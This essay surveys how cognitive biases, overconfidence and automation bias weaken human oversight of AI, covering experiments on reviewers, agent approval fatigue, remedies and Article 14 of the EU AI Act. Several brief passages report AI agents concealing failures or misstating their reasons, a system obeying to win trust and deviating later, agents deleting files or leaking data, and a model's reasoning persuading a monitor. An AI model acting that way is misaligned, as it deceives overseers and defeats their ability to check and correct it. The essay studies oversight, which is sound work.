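# Can human institutions oversee advanced AI despite cognitive bias and overconfidence?

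## Oversight decisions and the biases that affect them

Oversight of artificial intelligence means reviewing an AI system, or the company that built it, and being able to change what happens next. People do this work at several levels. A programmer reads code written by an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input) and decides whether it goes into the company's software. A frontier developer (a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable models) decides whether to continue a test of dangerous abilities after a model does something unexpected. A legislature decides what audits such companies must undergo.

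All three decisions require someone to judge incomplete evidence, and psychologists have documented errors in such judgments for half a century. A cognitive bias is an error that consistently leans in one direction. A programmer who reviews code less strictly because it looks tidy has a bias, unlike a tired programmer who misses occasional faults at random, and reviewing more tidy-looking code will not cancel it out. The worry about AI is that such biases, especially overconfidence, lead people at every level to accept what they should have questioned or, less often discussed, to stop what was safe.

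### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which policy documents often conflate. It uses "control" for measures that apply before or while a system runs, such as a hard limit on which files an agent may access or a requirement that a person approve each action. Oversight is either carried out by management and government or happens after the fact, and it includes accident reports, liability, appeals to a human, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave before release). Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight mostly finds them, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it is combined with some form of control; an anomaly alarm, for example, helps only if someone can stop the system when it goes off.

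On this scheme, the programmer who approves code before it takes effect exercises control. The staff who watch the test exercise oversight until they halt it, which is an act of control. The legislature has only oversight. Manheim and Homewood admit that the distinction depends partly on how a system is described. For example, a factory with a human quality inspector can be described as an automated line plus an overseer or as one system that includes a person. In common use, "oversight" covers both oversight and control.

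Oversight also depends a good deal on what happens when the person does nothing. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, borrows a scale of five arrangements: the machine offers options, acts once a person approves, acts unless a person vetoes, acts and then informs a person, or acts without telling anyone. An inattentive reviewer delays an agent that needs approval but lets through one that waits only for a veto.

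Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight depends on whether the reviewer can detect a failure. They suggest a rough measure of supervision that multiplies coverage (the share of cases somebody reviews), detection (the share of faults reviewers spot in those cases) and remediation (the share of spotted faults they correct). If these shares were, for example, 80%, 50% and 90%, reviewers would correct 36% of all faults. Bias can lower each factor by affecting where people look, what they notice and whether they act on it.

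But no cure for bias will fix a reviewer who does not understand the system. Someone who is merely fallible benefits from a second look; someone who lacks the knowledge to recognise a type of fault will miss it again. Manheim and Homewood's own example is AI-written code in complex software. Automated tests can check it, but they consider real-time human oversight of it "not meaningful", because even the people who actively develop such software often do not understand what a change will do. (A ten-line fix to a small program is presumably another matter.)

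### The main biases

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. For example, when an AI agent reports that all tests pass, a reviewer may skim past an odd line in the log that would have bothered her in a junior colleague's work.

Most of the other biases that matter here predate modern AI. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) was an early attempt to apply them to catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, argued that if people destroy the world, they will probably do it by mistake, so the mistakes people reliably make deserve study. He took his evidence from laboratory psychology.

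Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 15 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), cognitive scientists at Carleton University, expect the same effect when a respected AI researcher announces a date for the automation of all jobs and colleagues then give their own. An interviewer can also cause anchoring by asking an expert for a best guess before a range. The expert starts from the guess, moves outwards until the values seem implausible, and stops too soon. Yudkowsky notes that the Reactor Safety Study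 of 1975, a landmark in nuclear risk assessment, used this method.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. In Wason's 1960 experiment, subjects learned that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and could test as many other triplets as they liked before naming it. Someone who suspected "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and confidently announce the rule. The actual rule was any three ascending numbers, and only 21% found it. A safety test can fail in the same way if the testers try only inputs on which they expect the model to behave.

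Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so that it supports the conclusion one wants, whereas the participants in Wason's experiment didn't care what the rule was. Yudkowsky quotes a description that goes back to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, in which people ask whether the evidence *allows* a conclusion they want, but whether it *compels* one they don't want. An engineer with a release date and an ambiguous test result can pass the model without lying, by asking only whether the result allows a pass. Expertise doesn't protect against this bias. When Taber and Lodge gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action, the politically knowledgeable students showed more of it, because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked.

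Two other biases can affect the developer's decision to keep a test running. The sunk cost fallacy is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. The illusion of control is overestimating one's influence over events, which people do even in games of chance. Davies and Roy-Stang think developers in a race are especially prone to this illusion, since there is evidence that stress and competition make it worse.

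Legislatures tend to act after something has gone wrong, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city had been negligent in not hiring a watchman for a drawbridge, where negligence meant ignoring a foreseeable flood risk above 10%. Among people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Among those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. Telling a third group to guard against hindsight made almost no difference, as 56% of them found the city negligent.

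### Three meanings of overconfidence

Overconfidence is being surer than one's record or evidence warrants. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy showed that psychologists had been using the word for three different things, which do not rise and fall together. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too certain that your beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually measure overprecision by asking people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some number, such as the length of the Nile. The ranges people give contain the true number less than half the time.

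The first surprise in their review is that hard tasks produce overestimation together with *under*placement, while easy tasks do the reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation does not need vanity. After a quiz, a person has only a hazy impression of how it went, so her best estimate of her score lies between what she expected beforehand and that impression:

expected score = α × (prior expectation) + (1 − α) × (impression)

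The weight α on the prior lies between 0 and 1 and grows as her impression becomes less certain. She knows even less about how others did, so her estimate for them stays closer to the prior. Suppose she expected everyone to score 5 out of 10, and α is one half for herself and three quarters for the others. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 2, she guesses 3.5 for herself and 4.25 for the others. Both guesses are too high, but she thinks she did worse than they did. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 9, she guesses 7 for herself and 6 for the others. Both guesses are too low, but she thinks she did better than they did.

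Searching a large program for a subtle fault is hard. If the pattern carries over, reviewers will overestimate how much they caught and also assume that their colleagues catch more, which is a bad combination when several people sign off on the same change. Moore and Healy report no comparable reversal for overprecision, which grows or shrinks depending on how the question is asked but does not become underprecision. Of the three forms of overconfidence, overprecision is the most troublesome for anyone who has to act on an expert's estimated range.

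### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be right. Suppose a reviewer marks 100 code changes "90% sure this is safe". If about 90 of them turn out safe, she is well calibrated; if only 70 do, she is overconfident. Good judgement also requires telling safe changes from unsafe ones. In a company where 90% of changes are safe, a reviewer who says 90% about every change is perfectly calibrated, even though she cannot tell which ones are unsafe.

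Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people in 1977 which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that they were right. At odds up to 3 to 1 the answers were reasonably well calibrated. Beyond that, as Yudkowsky relates, extra confidence bought little accuracy:

| Odds people gave of being right | Share right, if calibrated | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
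| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | at least 99.9999% | 90% |

Professionals have also been overconfident in some well-known cases. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did. When physicians put the chance of pneumonia at around 88%, less than 20% of the patients had it, though doctors may reasonably lean towards a diagnosis that is dangerous to miss.

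Training reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. In one experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, people gave ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time but missed it 34% of the time. After feedback on their results and a long explanation of calibration, they missed 19% of the time. Yudkowsky makes an exception for probabilities that come from actuarial data or a precise, well-tested model, since lottery companies do know their odds. Almost none of the probabilities that people now give for an AI catastrophe have such a basis. He also uses one of his own forecasts as a warning. He had once put a 90% chance on artificial intelligence arriving between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, but by 2008 he called that statement "complete gibberish".

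### How well the findings hold up

Yudkowsky told sceptical readers that other researchers had already tested the obvious objections and that the results were robust. But he wrote this before psychology's replication crisis, when researchers could not reproduce the results of many published experiments, so it matters which of these findings have held up when repeated.

Most of the biases above appeared in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Anchoring, the sunk cost fallacy and framing effects (choosing differently when the same outcome is presented as a loss instead of a gain) showed up in a set of classic experiments and again in a later wave of the survey. Myside bias, a close relative of confirmation bias, did too. People agreed more readily with a ban on a German car in the United States than with a ban on an American car in Germany.

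Base-rate neglect did not replicate. In Kahneman and Tversky's original 1973 study, people judged from a description whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer, and their answers barely changed whether they were told that engineers made up 30% or 70% of the group. The new respondents did take the percentage into account. Consistent with this, Davies and Roy-Stang conclude from later reviews that people give background frequencies too little weight but do not ignore them. They also flag social priming (the idea that faint social cues steer behaviour) and ego depletion (the theory that willpower runs down with use) as contested.

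A bias can replicate but prove weaker than first reported. The best-known case is the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken woman with a history of activism and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second cannot be more likely, but 85% of the original subjects ranked it higher. In a replication that Davies and Roy-Stang cite, 58% did. Small payments for correct answers cut the error rate to 33%, and letting people consult two others cut it to about 17%. These results are more hopeful than Yudkowsky's view that incentives make little or no difference. With anchoring, warning people about the anchor does not help, but having them list reasons why it is irrelevant does.

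It is much less certain how far any of this applies to AI oversight. Davies and Roy-Stang discuss about twenty biases and suggest how most of them might distort the views of developers, policymakers or the public. They include remedies where they found any, but found none for framing. They chose the biases for perceived relevance from the more than 200 that researchers have named, which have no agreed classification. They mostly qualify their claims about AI with "could" or "might", and they propose experiments to test those claims but had not run them. The laboratory effects are mostly real, but that does not establish how large they are among professionals who review agents or approve releases, and a survey of the general public cannot establish it either.

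### Why AI is a hard case

People improve their calibration by making many predictions and learning how they turned out, but rare disasters provide too few outcomes to learn from. If each release of a new model carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a developer would get through ten releases without one about 90% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, the figure would be about 99%. Ten safe releases are therefore almost no evidence of which risk the developer is running, though they may feel like a strong record. Yudkowsky describes the same problem on flood plains, where residents assume the worst flood they remember is the worst possible, and where new dams stop small floods and so encourage people to build in the path of large ones.

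The experience people do gain goes out of date because AI models change within months. A reviewer who has learned where last year's agent made mistakes may look in the wrong places this year. Manheim and Homewood call this a treadmill, in which models improve faster than the methods for diagnosing their faults.

The people best placed to judge a frontier model usually work for the company that built it, which makes their judgment prone to motivated reasoning. Manheim and Homewood note that firms have reasons to hide failures, or at least not to search hard for them. Outside evaluators exist partly for this reason. METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own and studies the resulting risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities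 and for weaknesses in their safeguards.

The AI system itself can also influence the person overseeing it. Unlike a bridge, an AI agent often describes its own work to its inspector, in fluent prose that can persuade even when it is inaccurate. Davies and Roy-Stang encountered this problem while designing an experiment on the illusion of control, in which people would rate how closely an AI system followed their instructions. They concede that the design could not deal with a system that obeyed to win trust and departed from its instructions later.

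### Errors towards alarm

Bias can also make people overestimate danger. Moore and Healy list studies in which people overestimated unlikely risks, including cancer and injury in a terrorist attack. The availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, makes much-reported dangers seem too likely and dangers that have never occurred seem too unlikely. AI has dangers of both kinds. Films also supply examples, and Yudkowsky complained of news stories that cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. Davies and Roy-Stang add that people may take a few rare or already corrected safety failures as proof that AI is uncontrollable, and respond with precautions that hold back useful and safe technology.

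Finding a bias in someone's reasoning does not show whether their conclusion is true. If an optimist attributes fear of AI to the availability heuristic and a pessimist attributes optimism to motivated reasoning, they may both be right about each other, but the size of the risk remains as unclear as before. Yudkowsky advised refuting an opponent's factual errors first, and asked why the psychology would matter if there were none. He also warned that if merely suggesting a catastrophe were enough to shut down a project, scientists would stop making such suggestions, which he thought would be worse. He did not know how to solve this problem.

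## Why people who check AI output miss errors, and what helps them

A common safeguard against AI errors is to have a person check the output before it takes effect. This reviewer can mistakenly accept a wrong output or overrule a correct one. Public debate is mostly about the first mistake, but the second matters too. In some experiments, people who checked an AI system's answers ended up less accurate than the system alone.

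### One review, step by step

A radiologist who rates mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions from an AI system starts with some trust in the system, and trusts it more each time it turns out to be right. To build up this trust, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

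Those figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap exists because right advice helps. But wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals below their baseline.

The AI's suggestion also anchors the radiologist's judgment, much as the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune anchored people's estimates, except that she has good reason to take the suggestion seriously. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Confirmation bias can then affect her search. If the system suggests that an image is normal, she may look for signs that it is.

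People who check AI output also have limited time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as working out where the AI was weak and looking for undeserved points there. This saves time but misses errors where nobody expects them.

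People struggle to stay attentive when errors are rare. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, describes a radiologist who drifts, after the hundredth scan, from evaluating the image to confirming what the machine found. Most experiments do not reproduce such low error rates because they need enough errors to measure how often people catch them. In the Dratsch experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. People reviewing a system that errs once in a hundred cases have much less reason to expect an error, so they may catch a smaller share.

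A reviewer who spots a problem still has to decide to overrule the system. Faas and colleagues, citing Sterz and colleagues, list four conditions for this. She needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see that something is wrong, control over her own conduct (she isn't exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. A junior employee who must explain every rejection to her manager may in practice lack the power to change the outcome, even if her job description grants it.

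People can also give a system too little weight. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk assessment tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. Doctors may have made a similar mistake in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through up to six written cases, and half the doctors used a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical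 Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors who had the model gained almost nothing from it, either because they distrusted it or because they didn't know how to question it.

### When a reviewer does more harm than good

Some simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer helps. Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. The reviewer catches a share *h* of the wrong outputs, and she wrongly overrules a share *f* of the correct ones. Assume that overruling always flips the result, so that a wrong output becomes correct and a correct output becomes wrong. The share of errors after review is then

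e × (1 − h) + f × (1 − e)

The first part is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she introduces. Review lowers the number of errors only if this sum is smaller than e, which means

h × e > f × (1 − e)

For example, suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors but also overrules 5% of the correct outputs. She catches 20 of the 50 errors and misses 30. Overruling 5% of the 950 correct outputs adds 47.5 errors, so the total rises from 50 to about 78.

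The better the AI system, the more careful a reviewer has to be about overruling it. The table assumes throughout that the reviewer catches 40% of errors.

| AI error rate | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors she catches | Share of correct outputs she can wrongly overrule before review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

The assumption about flipping fits questions with two possible answers. It fits software less well, because a programmer who wrongly rejects a sound change usually causes a delay, not a new fault. The two mistakes can also differ greatly in how much harm they do. The reviewer in the example removes 20 errors and adds 47.5, so she is still worth having if an error that gets through is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. She is clearly worth having if the error would delete a customer database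 and the rejection would waste an hour. The inequality is more worrying for decisions such as diagnoses or benefit claims, where both mistakes can hurt someone.

Experiments broadly fit this account. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results by task: the combination tended to lose accuracy in making decisions and to gain in creating content. The combination usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the people, but it did better than either alone when the people were better. This was presumably because they could tell which outputs to overrule. Vaccaro's team found no overall effect in the studies from 2022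 and 2023 alone, so the average loss is not inevitable, and it was measured with AI systems that are now old.

### Two experiments on checking a chatbot's answers

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to see how well people without specialist knowledge could judge a model's answers. This is a central problem of scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers told participants that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", which is roughly what a sensible user believes about any chatbot.

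The first experiment had 192 participants, recruited online. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they estimated the probability that their answer was right, discussed the question with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly beforehand, got three of the four right.

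On their own, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. After the conversation they were right 71% of the time, but the model alone scored 75%. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81%. They moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong, so they weren't simply copying it.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had earlier answered wrong, and 72 of them got it right, so h in the inequality is about 38%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have got about 18% of the other questions wrong, which is f. In every 100 questions, they removed about 9 of the model's 25 errors and added about 13 new ones. This slightly overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot had given the correct answer during the conversation.

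People recruited online for a short task, with no other sources to consult, may not resemble serious reviewers, so the second experiment used 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom whom the researchers had screened for commitment. Each answered 48 questions on the same kinds of topics over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer and argument by GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, or about 16 hours per person across all the questions, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

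The freelancers finished with an accuracy of about 74%. A separate group of ten people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers scored 73%. This group was too small for firm conclusions, but two of its members scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the answers. (Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost everyone.)

Most troublingly, participants on average leaned towards GPT-4's answer after reading it and leaned further towards it after doing their own research, even when it was wrong. The same happened among those offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the argument. An argument for a wrong answer can contain many true statements, so a reviewer who confirms five of them may feel that she has checked it thoroughly.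 The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. Current models would get more of these questions right, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at noticing the remaining errors.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. A good strategy may simply have been to answer if they knew the answer and otherwise defer to the model. That works as long as people know things the model does not, which is less often the case with newer models.

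### Evidence from people doing their own jobs

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, doctors diagnosed cases less accurately when given flawed AI recommendations, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% for doctors with sound recommendations and 73.3% for those with flawed ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

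That gap is an average over all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound recommendations. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger still. All participants had AI training and access to AI, so the trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but not whether the training made them less so.

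Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found a much weaker effect. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate automation bias because their participants have little reason to care. But that doesn't explain why the radiologists, who were experts, followed bad suggestions in large numbers when reading mammograms.

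A trial in real clinics also found little sign of copying. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors with the chatbot probably did not paste in its assessments. But this comparison does not show what they would have done if the chatbot had made a serious mistake.

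How much people rely on AI also seems to depend on how much they know about it, but the relationship isn't linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some reviewers worse, because they might go from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much.

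### Agents produce more than people can review

In all of these experiments, the reviewer had one answer to check and some minutes to do it. An AI agent gives her far more to check, because it makes a plan, calls tools, edits files, passes information to other agents and writes an account of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't keep up, and that developers have made the problem worse by designing agents for speed and accuracy while leaving users to supervise them as best they can.

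Mitchell and colleagues argue that somebody has to supervise an AI agent while it works, because the final output may look fine even though the agent did something harmful along the way, such as deleting a file or sending out private data. Testing beforehand can't cover every sequence of actions, since the point of an agent is that nobody has to specify them. But the agent generates its intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully read them. In practice, it stops now and then to ask for permission, and users click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

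Experienced programmers cope with checking an AI agent's work by taking shortcuts. Some assume that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. These habits are reasonable for routine work, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests find only the faults they check for. The agent's own report can't be relied on to reveal these problems, because agents sometimes conceal failures or misstate why they acted.

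Reviewers also miss errors because there are often too many outputs to check. If an agent produces 1,000 outputs and a reviewer checks a random 100, catching 40% of the errors in them, she catches only about 4% of all errors. She also wrongly overrules fewer correct outputs than if she checked them all, so her review makes little difference either way. She does better if she can choose outputs that are more likely to be wrong. In a group where 30% are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors can wrongly overrule up to 17% of the correct outputs before her review does more harm than good. However, it is hard to find such a group without reading every output.

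Mitchell and colleagues also argue that relying on AI agents can erode the skill needed to check their work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when she has to take over. A programmer who stops writing code gradually loses the knowledge she needs to review it, and someone who has used agents from the start may never acquire that knowledge. Developers also commonly train models on human feedback, so if tired users approve bad work, their approvals could train the next model to produce similar work.

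The paper argues a position rather than reporting an experiment. Much of its evidence about agents comes from early studies and programmers' accounts of their own work, and its evidence on loss of skill comes partly from other kinds of automation. Its claim that agents produce too much to read is hard to dispute, but it is much less certain how quickly reviewers lose their skills and whether they lose the ones they need to catch errors.

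### Remedies and where they fail

One of the simplest remedies is to have reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the AI's, so that the AI's answer cannot influence it. Every participant in both of Recchia's experiments did this, yet they still moved strongly towards the model's answer afterwards. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the answer first, so we don't know whether participants would otherwise have moved further. The method works best when reviewers have good grounds for their first judgment, and these participants were close to guessing. It also means doing the work twice, which is feasible for reading a mammogram but not for writing a program that took an AI agent six hours.

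Another remedy is to show arguments for both sides. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave half of the participants two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation. The odds these participants gave to the model's answer then rose about threefold on average, compared with fivefold in the other group. They also did better on the questions the model had got wrong. But the researchers had not planned this analysis either, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly (73% against 69%). The probabilities stated by the group with both arguments were less accurate, probably because the other group had put more trust in a model that was right three times out of four.

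Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when weak AI models acted as judges. Arguments from both sides helped when the stronger model was wrong but hurt when it was right. For a reviewer whose main job is to prevent rare disasters, the benefit may outweigh the harm. The method requires someone to reduce the decision to two options, which is difficult when the question is whether anything is wrong with 3,000 lines of code.

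The way a system explains its answer also affects how well people catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several explanation formats with radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors are used to seeing, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Explanations do not reliably help people catch errors, and in some studies they have increased people's trust in incorrect advice.

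Mitchell and colleagues recommend friction, meaning software that slows the user down at important moments. A forced pause might interrupt the habit of clicking "approve", but extra time helps only if people spend it looking for evidence against the output. Participants in Recchia's second experiment had about 20 minutes for each question, and some had to keep checking even after they had reached a conclusion. They used that time and became more confident in wrong answers. A pause that required the reviewer to name the most likely fault might work better, but that is a guess.

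Employers could also plant errors in the AI output, much as airports add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. Reviewers would meet errors more often and so have a reason to stay alert. Their employer could measure h, which is otherwise unknown because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed, and could estimate f from how often reviewers reject outputs known to be good. But people can plant only errors they have thought of, so reviewers may get better at spotting those without getting better at spotting the unfamiliar errors of a new model. Frequent planted errors could also make reviewers overrule more correct outputs.

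The World Economic Forum piece proposes that people keep their skills by regularly practicing without the AI system, as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. In its example, a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may no longer notice when an important clause is missing. Drafting some contracts herself would help her keep that ability. But companies have a reason not to pay for this practice, since the AI system was meant to save her time. Practice also preserves only the skills a person already had, so it won't help her judge work she could never have done unaided.

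AI can also assist the reviewer, but this didn't improve scores overall in Recchia's second experiment. Half of the participants received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check GPT-4's answer. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. In the first wave of participants, the list made people significantly worse. The difference vanished in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added the payment for correct answers. Specialists judged that only about 40% of the questions would have led a layperson in a useful direction, so a better model might write a more helpful list. But the reviewer then has to trust the assistant, which may also miss errors. In a test that Anthropic described in September 2026, the reasoning of the model under review persuaded an automated monitor too.

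As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of this kind, with human judges and a modern frontier model, had beaten showing people the model's own answer and argument. They had tested only simple methods themselves. Still, a company that adds a checking procedure should not assume that it works. It should compare the procedure with no review, and with reviewers working without the procedure.

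### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and safety components of certain products. It requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

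These duties do not apply yet. An amending law in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the focus on making people aware of automation bias. A provider might think it had done enough by adding a paragraph about the bias to the manual. The trial in Pakistan suggests this could achieve little, because flawed advice misled doctors even after 20 hours of instruction. Warnings also didn't help the people who judged the flooded drawbridge in hindsight. Laux and Ruschemeier want courts and regulators to read Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce the bias.

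Laux and Ruschemeier also think the law puts the duty on the wrong party, the provider, or at least on only one of the right ones. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system decides how many cases each doctor must review in an hour and whether doctors get into trouble for disagreeing with it. The provider controls little more than the system's design and instructions. Article 26 requires the hospital (a "deployer" under the Act) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The article does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should cover the causes of bias that deployers control.

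Enforcement would be difficult. A doctor who accepts one wrong diagnosis may have been biased or may have made an ordinary mistake, and it takes many decisions to tell which. A court would probably have to rely on psychologists to examine the working conditions and records, such as time stamps that show approvals a few seconds apart.

Sometimes it is unclear what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider says its hiring software is fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% threshold. A reviewer who accepts the result may have deferred to the machine, or she may have reasonably concluded that a difference of one person among 20 applicants doesn't prove anything.

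The law also addresses only reviewers' over-reliance on AI output, not the opposite mistake of overruling it too often. A provider could protect itself by attaching many warnings to its output, which might lead reviewers to overrule it too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred this on principle, because it keeps the decision with a person even if that leads to some human error. As the arithmetic above shows, it can lead to many errors when the system is usually right. Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on all the relevant biases, including algorithm aversion. They think the best method is to test each oversight arrangement for bias, but they doubt that anyone would require such expensive testing for all high-risk systems.

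Article 14 also doesn't apply to certain systems that would otherwise count as high-risk if the provider concludes that they pose no significant risk, for example because they only support a human assessment. But if people tend to follow the machine, a system meant to support a decision can end up making it. No authority reviews the provider's conclusion in advance.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

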